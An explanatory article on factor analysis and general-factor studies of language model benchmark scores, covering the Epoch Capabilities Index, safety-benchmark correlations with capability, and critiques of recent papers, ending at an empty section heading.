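*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to published results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes it as the first factor analysis of this kind. The team included Andrew Conway, who developed process overlap theory with Kovacs, and José Hernández-Orallo, who had proposed measuring capability and generality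 separately. The tasks included summarising news articles, solving school mathematics problems and predicting the next word of a text. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56.

A rule that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors. Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text), after the tasks with the highest loadings on each. The largest factor explained 33% of the variance and the other two 31% and 17%. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

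Their best evidence for this came from instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to do what users ask. Models with this training tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), so the two cannot be a single ability. Larger models, however, tended to be better on all three factors.

The sample of 29 models was very small for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. A second, Bayesian analysis found nearly the same factors, but it used the same models, so it could not correct for an unusual sample. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27.

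Finding three factors also does not rule out a general one above them. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, which correlated at 0.22 with each other. Factoring these correlations again, as Thurstone eventually did with his abilities, gives a higher factor with loadings of 0.51 for reasoning, 0.43 for language modelling and almost exactly 1 for comprehension. The general factor would then be comprehension under another name, much as *g* and fluid intelligence are hard to tell apart in people. (With 29 models the correlation of 0.22 could easily be zero or twice as large, so these loadings are only a rough guide.)

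### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results. Many were near-copies, so the researchers used a clustering program to remove redundant models, then removed models that had the same size as another and a similar name. This left 591 models, and larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave much the same results. But names are a crude guide to whether models are related, since two models with quite different names may be retrained versions of the same original.

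Ilić and Gignac chose twelve tests to represent four of the broad abilities in the CHC scheme: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99, with an average of 0.73. The average for people is usually between 0.45 and 0.50.

The researchers had planned to fit a model with a general factor above the four broad abilities, but it produced some negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one factor and with two factors fitted badly. The researchers settled on a model in which every test loads on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also share a separate factor. They also let the test-specific parts of three pairs of similar tests correlate. This model fitted acceptably, and its general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. A mathematics test had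 the highest loading, 0.96.

The general factor is strong, but like Spearman's, it could not explain the correlations by itself. The final model's good fit is weaker evidence than a good fit for the planned model would have been, because the researchers arrived at the final model after seeing where the others failed.

Ilić and Gignac suggest several reasons why the correlations were higher than in people. Models do not get tired, so they can answer thousands of questions, and long tests contain less random error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and nine of its twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in dozens of school and professional subjects. Ilić and Gignac doubt that narrowness is the whole explanation, because even the verbal tests in the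 Wechsler batteries correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. But their own three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so using all three added almost no information beyond what one would have provided.

They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it represents intelligence or achievement. Gignac had argued in another paper that year that language models may show mostly achievement, because an intelligence test has to be new to whoever takes it and a model may have been trained on similar material. In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman had proposed giving a computer a specially written battery of IQ tests, with no chance for its programmers to add data or programs afterwards. Correlations between scores cannot distinguish intelligence from achievement, since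 a pupil who learns quickly and a pupil who has studied every subject for years will both do well on everything.

### Components as predictors

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used PCA to help predict how well models would do on difficult tasks. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which are trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes built in the same way. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Ilić had reported a similar result in 2023, with one factor explaining 85% of the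 variance on two public leaderboards.

Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same amount of computation. This allowed Ruan and colleagues to put all the families into one forecast. They predicted the share of a task that a model would get right with a formula of the type

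σ(β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α),

where the three *S*'s are the model's component scores, the β's and α are numbers fitted separately for each task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. Large models had seemed to improve suddenly and unpredictably on some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The component scores predicted these improvements much better than the amount of training computation did. In May 2024, the researchers also published forecasts for future models, and the forecasts for these tasks held up on models released that summer. In another test, they used the scores of models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict its scores as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps.

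Spearman hoped for predictions like these when he proposed using Greek marks to select administrators. But they worked best with three numbers for each model rather than one, and the weights varied from task to task. Programming skill mattered a great deal for work as an agent, so two models with the same general score could be quite differently suited to it.

### Checking safety tests against capability

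Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the first component to examine the safety benchmarks that developers often report as evidence of how safe a model is. The title refers to presenting ordinary progress as progress on safety, which a developer can do if a better safety score just reflects a more capable model.

The researchers calculated a capability score for each model from the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks. This component explained 78.3% of the variance among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models, which have had further training in conversation. They then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark and correlated the two rankings. They scored every benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model:

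| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
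| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked capability. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, is also one of the eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used to calculate their general component.

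One of their cases shows how a score can mix calibration with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets the better score. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

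A high correlation with capability shows that a safety benchmark adds little information to a general capability score, and that the problem it measures may shrink without special work. The benchmark can still have value, because users benefit when models stop repeating misconceptions, even if they stop because they know more.

The negative correlations also show that the positive manifold among models depends on which tests are in the battery. If the battery had included the tests of flattery and of resistance to tricks, its correlations would not all have been positive. Researchers find a general factor among benchmarks of capability, which leave out other traits, just as IQ tests leave out personality.

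### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |

Much of the gap between the 33% figure and the others comes from the method. Burnell and colleagues rotated their axes so that each factor belonged to its own group of tasks, which spreads the variance across the factors, whereas PCA puts as much of it as possible on the first component. An equally weighted sum of the 27 standardised scores would have explained (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component would have explained at least that much.

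The chat models' twelve benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.675. For that average, the same formula gives a first component that explains 70% of the variance, almost exactly what Ren and colleagues found. The size of their first component therefore adds very little information beyond the average correlation.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a table with few gaps, and most tables of benchmark scores are largely empty. Testers lose interest in a benchmark once every new model scores close to 100%, and few people test old models on new benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, adapted item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Their version is the basis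 of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the single scale for AI models that Epoch AI publishes.

The method works like this:

1. Give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b. All of these are unknown at the start.
2. Predict each model's score on each benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))). This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker one close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%.
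3. Compare the predictions with the scores that exist, and adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the squared errors are as small as possible. (A small penalty discourages extreme values.)
4. Fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one old benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1.

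The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and the first ARC-AGI test. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points on the index for WeirdML, but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range of capability.

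Fitting all the scores together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model X, from 2023, took only the old benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model Y took both. It scored 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, and 27% on the new one, which puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 3. Model Z, from 2025, took only the new benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. X and Z are now on the same scale, and the method predicts that X would have scored about 5% on the new benchmark.

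An error in one estimate carries through the chain to the others. If Y's developers had trained it specially for the old benchmark, the estimate of its capability would be too high. The new benchmark would then look harder than it is, and Z would look more capable than it is. Such errors partly cancel out when many models link each pair of benchmarks.

The published index now uses 41 benchmarks and a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve reveal little about capability. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. This choice raises questions about what the units mean.

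### How the index differs from PCA

The index assumes that one number per model is enough, whereas PCA also calculates further components. But the index, like a factor model, predicts particular scores, so it can be shown to be wrong.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model, but they wanted to see how well a single number could predict benchmark scores. The predictions worked fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The errors followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

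The other important difference is that the index assumes an S-shaped curve between ability and score. PCA can produce a second component when the relation between two scores is curved, even if one ability determines both, as in the earlier example of an easy test and a hard one. The index can account for such curved relations with a single number, provided that the real curves have roughly the assumed shape.

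PCA gives each benchmark one weight for all models, based on how the scores vary and correlate in the sample. In Epoch AI's index, a benchmark's effect on a model's estimate depends on the model. For example, a school arithmetic test provides a good deal of information about a weak model but almost none about a strong one.

The results of both methods still depend on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155 can have a mathematics index of 160, which means that its mathematics scores are typical of a model with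 a general index of 160.

### "Claudiness"

Language models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which makes a single index easier to defend. Epoch AI compared model rankings across a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Some pairs share so few models that their correlation is unreliable, since two unrelated rankings of five models correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The correlations are also higher when the models come from many different years, because a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on nearly any benchmark.

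Greg Burnham examined what a single number leaves out in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which applies PCA to the data behind the index. Burnham kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had several scores on a benchmark because testers had let it reason for different lengths of time, he took the highest. He then filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models, giving the closest ones more weight. (He first converted the scores to a scale that stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%.)

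Filling in the missing scores was necessary, but it probably affects the result. The substitute scores follow patterns already in the data and leave out whatever is peculiar to the model whose score is missing. The leading component may therefore look somewhat larger than it would in a complete table.

The first component explained about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, as expected when scores are positively correlated. The twelve largest ranged only from 0.19, for very hard mathematics problems, to 0.30, for graduate-level science questions, so the component is close to a plain average of the scores.

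To see which of the other components were more than chance, Burnham compared them with components calculated from random numbers in a table of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce. The second component had these as its largest weights:

| What the benchmark tests | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks from a simulated company | 0.42 |
| Using a computer's screen and programs (two benchmarks) | 0.37 and 0.35 |
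| Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| The hardest mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first described a high score on this component as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said the pattern was Claude's. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

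The second component shows only that Claude models were weaker at vision and mathematics than other models with similar general scores. Its minus signs do not mean that skill at using a computer makes a model worse at mathematics. The first component's weights are all positive, so the second had to have some negative ones. The five Claude models are successive products of one company, so they are closer to one case than five. Still, the index's errors on its programming and image benchmarks had been in the same direction, and the pattern fits what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time.

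### One deep ability, or everything at once

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

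In both worlds, a model's score on each benchmark can be modeled as the sum of a part *E* that is the same for all benchmarks and a part that is independent for each. If *E* has a variance of 0.73 and each independent part has a variance of 0.27, every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.73. In the deep world, *E* is the model's general ability and the independent parts are quirks of the benchmarks. In the contingent world, *E* is how much the developer spent on each of its many projects, and the independent parts are how well each project went. Because the equations are identical, PCA, factor analysis and the index give the same answer in both worlds.

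Thomson used dice to make the same point about schoolchildren, but the alternative to a general ability is easier to believe for language models. His explanation relied on mental bonds, which nobody has seen, whereas companies have budgets, and a rich one can afford more computation, data and engineers for every subject at once. The common cause would then lie outside the models. The first component would still be a useful summary of them, but it would reflect the industry's priorities and could change with them.

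AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could only play Go. But as language models grew, training them only to predict ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at one language task after another, which looks like the deep world.

Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming and agentic tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need if one ability improved everything. Even this is not conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks might also help with others. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse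 text prediction, which also fits a world with more than one ability.

Both explanations can be partly right, and forecasts depend on how much each contributes. To the extent that the deep explanation is right, models will acquire skills that nobody trained them for, and a rising general score is a sign that they may have abilities nobody has tested. If the contingent explanation is mostly right, developers have to pay for each improvement. Burnham notes that progress could still be broad and fast, but only for as long as developers have the money to keep working on everything.

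More benchmarks of the usual kind would not help distinguish between the explanations, because developers work on whatever those benchmarks measure. Burnham suggests finding a test of something unusual that is absent from the training data, and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. They should correlate in the deep world but not in the contingent one. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for the models. Burnham also suspects a bias in which tests become known, since a benchmark attracts more attention when the best models do badly on it.

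## Whether the general factor in AI scores holds up, 2026

Studies published up to 2025 treated their language models as a single group, even when the models were released years apart. They therefore did not establish whether the general factor stays the same from one generation of models to the next, or how much of it comes from new models outperforming old ones. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute examined both questions in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and concluded that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened since.

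### Thirty-nine models and fourteen benchmarks

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. He says that 42% of the possible scores were present, but the 246 he counts out of 546 come to 45%. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common for him to correlate every pair. All 28 correlations were positive and averaged 0.82.

His main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks. These were MMLU (the multiple-choice exam that supplied most of Ilić and Gignac's tests), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The first principal component explained 90% of the variance and had nearly equal weights on all five. Without GPQA Diamond, he could use 22 models, and the first component explained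 93%.

### Newer models are better at everything

A sample that covers several years can produce a large first component even if there is no general factor among models of the same age. Suppose that scores on every benchmark rise by 20 points a year, and that the scores of models of the same age vary independently across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. Among models of the same age, one that is good at programming is then no more likely than the others to be good at mathematics.

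If a table combines models released evenly over three years, and scores rise 20 points a year, release date adds a variance of 300 to every benchmark (20² times 0.75, the variance of the release dates in years). Independent differences add 100, so any two benchmarks correlate at 300/400, or 0.75. With five benchmarks, the first component explains 80% of the variance. It mostly measures when a model came out, much as the first component of test scores from a group of five-year-olds and adults mostly measures age.

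Epoch AI gives the same warning about the correlations that support its own index. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, correlate highly with the length of the tasks that models can complete, even though current models differ on the two. Epoch AI suggests that the wide range of dates helps explain this correlation.

To remove the effect, Krakauer detrended the scores by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. If the line predicts 70 for a model's release date and the model scored 76, its detrended score is 6. Spearman had done something similar when he compared each schoolboy's class rank with his rank by age.

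The trend lines rose by between 9 points a year (MMLU) and 34 points a year (MATH). Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. With these trends removed, all ten correlations between the five benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. Models that scored unusually high on one benchmark for their release date usually did so on the others too, so release date cannot fully explain the general factor.

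Release dates account for a large part of the general factor in AI benchmark scores. If release date explains about 60% of a typical benchmark's variance and the other 40% correlates at 0.71 across benchmarks, the raw correlation between benchmarks should be about 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.88, which is almost exactly what a first component of 90% implies. About two thirds of that correlation comes from release dates. Removing the date trend lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%, but this drop understates the effect because the 77% is a share of the remaining variance. As a share of the original variance, it is only about 31%.

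Detrending can also remove too little or too much. Scores that approach 100% rise along a curve, and Krakauer himself found that an S-shaped curve fitted the best MMLU and GPQA Diamond scores better than a straight line. Subtracting a straight line leaves part of that curve in the scores, where it may look like a general ability. But if newer models have more general ability, subtracting the trend removes some of it. The detrended figure is therefore best read more narrowly, as a measure of how strongly scores on different tests correlate among models of the same age.

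### The supposed decline

Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis within each, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

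His explanation is that in 2023 every company used the same method, training larger models on more data, so all abilities rose together. Afterwards the companies' methods diverged. For example, some models began to reason at length before answering, and others learned to use tools such as code interpreters.

The 64% provides almost no evidence because it comes from only four models. Two unrelated sets of four scores typically have a correlation of about 0.58, positive or negative, by chance. In a sample this small, the first component of four unrelated benchmarks would therefore explain about 60% of the variance. With three models the figure is about 70%, so the 79% for the earliest period is not informative either.

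Krakauer also points to the second component in the last period, whose eigenvalue of 1.88 is above 1, a common rule-of-thumb cutoff for a meaningful component. But four models allow at most three components, with a total variance of 4, so they average 1.33 and the second can easily exceed 1 by chance. The 1.88 must also be on a different scale from the percentages, since a first component with 64% of the total leaves only 1.44 for the others. Krakauer acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor from four models.

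The fall in the first component's share of the variance, from 92% to 80%, rests on eight models in the first period and seven in the second. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 about four times in ten for any one pair of benchmarks. The average of six pairs varies less by chance, but all six come from the same few models. Krakauer found that the first component in each period was larger than chance would produce, but he did not test whether the two differed.

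Comparing similar models would lower the correlations even in a large sample. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a benchmark-specific part whose standard deviation stays at 1. If the general part has a standard deviation of 3, benchmarks correlate at 0.9 and the first component of four benchmarks explains 92.5% of the variance. If the models are more alike and the general part's standard deviation is only 1, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component explains 62.5%. This reproduces the whole decline from 92% to 64% without any model becoming more specialised.

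The models probably did become more alike on these benchmarks. Average scores on the five-benchmark battery rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, and models have less room to differ as scores approach 100%.

Krakauer argues that a shared trend over time cannot explain the decline, because the models within each period came out only a few months apart. He adds that on five benchmarks the first component explained 77% of the variance for April to September 2024, the same share as for all 19 models after detrending. But his period of highest correlation lasted thirteen months, and on his own trend line MATH scores rise by more than 30 points in that time. The next period lasted only about six months, so the longer one contained more of the shared trend. The matching 77% figures give his argument little support, because the detrended sample includes the models from 2023, when the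 factor was supposedly at its strongest.

When he added the models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Krakauer argues that the early models hide the later decline in this cumulative analysis. That is possible, but the same models also keep the range of dates wide. A test for a turning point in the sequence gave a *p*-value of 0.004. As he notes, each step shares all but one of its models with the step before, so the *p*-value can't be interpreted in the usual way.

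Krakauer's finding that the effective number of dimensions on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 is weaker evidence of change than it seems. He calculates this number by squaring the sum of the eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their squares. The eigenvalues he lists for all 19 models (4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03) give about 1.2, and he reports 1.23 elsewhere in the paper.

He also reports that adding the model DeepSeek V3 turned the first component's weights by 6.4 degrees. He calls this a "great rotation" and takes it to mean that general intelligence in AI now consists of something different. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights point in almost the same direction and would rank nearly all models in the same order.

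The evidence supports a strong general factor in these benchmarks throughout 2023 and 2024, and does not show that the factor has weakened. A better test would run the same difficult benchmarks on a few dozen models from each period, chosen so that their general scores are equally spread out in each period.

### Why the remaining correlations are negative

To test whether the general factor hides more specialised abilities, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concluded that the general factor does hide specialisation, and that once it is removed, more of one ability means less of another.

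An average close to −0.24 is guaranteed, however, whatever the models are like:

1. Standardise the five scores and give them equal weights, as the first component very nearly does. Subtracting the component then amounts to subtracting each model's own average from each of its five scores.
2. The five remainders of any model add up to zero, because they are distances from their own average. A model cannot be above its average on everything.
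3. Since the sum is zero for every model, its variance is zero. That variance is also the sum of the five remainders' variances plus the covariances of all 20 ordered pairs (each pair counted in both directions).
4. If each remainder has a variance of *v* and the average covariance is *c*, then 5*v* + 20*c* = 0, so *c* = −*v*/4. The average correlation is −1/4.

For *p* benchmarks, the average correlation is −1/(*p* − 1). Five sets of random numbers treated in this way would also give about −0.25, so the average of −0.24 is not evidence of hidden specialisation, and neither is a majority of negative correlations.

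The same arithmetic undermines another of Krakauer's findings. He found that four of the six pairs of benchmarks kept the same sign from one period to the next, and took this as evidence of real trade-offs. But all four were negative, and with four benchmarks the average across pairs has to be about −1/3, so most pairs should be negative in any period.

Individual pairs can still be informative if they are far from −0.25. Three of them stand out, and the detrended scores, from which he had not subtracted any component, show the same pattern:

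| Pair of benchmarks | First component removed | Only release date removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | 0.47 |

Krakauer calls MATH and GPQA Diamond a reasoning group, and GSM8K and HumanEval an execution group. The contrast between them is the second principal component, which explains about 7% of the total variance, or two thirds of what the first leaves over. If the remainders were only noise of equal size, the largest component among them would typically get a little under half. Nineteen models are few, but the grouping is probably not an accident of the sample. (His own test rejects the second component because it is below 1.48, the level that shuffled scores exceed one time in twenty. After a first component of 4.50 only about 0.5 is left, so no second component could have passed.)

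Models that were good at GSM8K for their date also tended to be good at GPQA Diamond, with a correlation of 0.47 (right-hand column of the table), which rules out a trade-off between the two. The −0.80 means only that a model's lead on one was often larger than its lead on the other.

Difficulty could also explain the two groups. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA Diamond, and strong models reached high scores on them earlier. That difference alone could produce a second component, as in the earlier example of an easy test and a hard one. Comparing easy and hard reasoning tests with easy and hard programming tests would show whether the groups reflect subject or difficulty.

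### Size as the hidden variable

Detrending scores by date doesn't correct for model size, because models released in the same month can still differ enormously in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis by Ryan Kearns, makes size the main objection to earlier work. Kearns argues that factor analyses of language models often lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they are supposed to measure, because the largest factor is a stand-in for the number of parameters.

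The thesis compares three ways of modelling results from a public leaderboard. Ordinary factor analysis ignores the size of the AI models. The forecasting method of Ruan and colleagues assumes that ability grows with computation, but treats the principal components as free of measurement error. Kearns combined the two in a "structured capabilities" model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. The dominant factor disappeared under this model. It also fitted the data better than factor analysis after accounting for complexity, and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the forecasting method did.

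This is good evidence that size produces much of the positive manifold among language models, but the models may still have general ability. If making a model larger improves it at everything, the extra size may be producing general ability, and a statistical model that accounts for size separately will leave little for a general factor to explain. Similarly, adults outscore five-year-olds on every test because they are older, but they are also better at thinking. The thesis does show that a first component taken from models of very different sizes is of little use for predicting how two models of the same size will compare.

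### Why studies find one, two or three factors

Researchers studying language models have disagreed even about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three, Ilić found one, and Burnham, in an analysis for Epoch, found two. The ADeLe Team, a research group that includes Hernández-Orallo, attributes the disagreement to two differences between testing AI and testing people.

The population of AI models keeps changing, whereas the structure of human abilities changes far more slowly. Factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all models of a generation share or lack, but the next generation may differ in that ability, and a new factor will then appear. Psychologists also spent decades making their test batteries broad, while AI researchers use whatever benchmarks exist, most of which test a few kinds of skill.

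Both points are right, but the disagreement also comes from the analysts' choices, such as whether to rotate the factors and how large a component must be to count. Different methods could have given different numbers of factors even for the same table.

Language models can have only one to three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others. The ADeLe Team also considers these two claims inconsistent, though it gives a reason they are compatible. If every model is excellent at recalling facts and poor at remembering yesterday's conversation, all are jagged in the same way, and a single factor can still account for the differences between them.

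Their alternative is to fix the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from the scores. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") uses 18 scales, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of various sciences. Each question gets a rating on every scale, based on a written guide, for how much of that ability it demands. The researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand, which gives the model a profile on the same 18 scales. They predict whether the model will get a new question right by comparing this profile with the question's demands.

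The researchers tested the method on pairs of questions, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, and checked whether the method rated the model more likely to get the first one right. Guessing would succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the method succeeded 88% of the time on new questions from familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar tasks. For the smallest model tested, with about a billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 73%.

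The ADeLe Team also used the scales to compare the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks actually measured with those its designers said it measured. The two lists had no abilities in common for nine of the benchmarks, and for the other five, at most 40% of the abilities on either list were on both.

Like Hernández-Orallo's earlier measures of capability and generality, a profile on fixed scales does not depend on which other models are in the sample. The researchers chose to use 18 scales before seeing any results, so the scales cannot show how many abilities there are. Scores on them could correlate so strongly across models that one number would predict nearly as well as the full profile, but the ADeLe Team reports that a single dimension predicts less well than several. The team considers the initial choice of scales less important than checking their predictions.

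### People and models on the same axes

A single scale has a more serious problem when it includes people as well as models. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the best model in a September 2026 comparison scored 95%, while a skilled person without training in the subject scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On abstract puzzles such as the first ARC-AGI tests, most people get nearly everything right and many models do badly. Under the Epoch Capabilities Index, a higher score on any benchmark must mean higher capability. No single number could fit both results, because the puzzles would place the person above those models and the science questions would place the person below them.

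The comparison therefore uses four abilities for each model instead of one. It also includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and treats them as further models. Each benchmark has its own positive weight for each ability, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the index's S-shaped curve. The researchers named the four abilities based on the benchmarks with the clearest weights. The names are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers mainly old question-answering tests.

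The scores alone did not determine these axes. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs of the program settled on two different sets of axes that fit the data about equally well. The researchers faced Thurstone's difficulty of choosing between them, so they assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts on every axis, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the one before. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, though four still placed the groups of people differently. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed even with both assumptions.

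At the end of August 2026, six of the ten runs put the best models above every group of people on scientific knowledge, about level with skilled non-experts on agentic tasks, and between average people and experts on fluid intelligence. In the other four runs, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. (GPT-6.2 Astra, which later scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, came out after these estimates.)

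The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did. This is strong evidence that a single axis cannot describe people and language models together. It is weaker evidence against a single axis for the models alone, because much of the improvement could come from fitting the people. A general factor can describe the differences within each group fairly well even if the two groups have quite different profiles.

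### Two models with the same index

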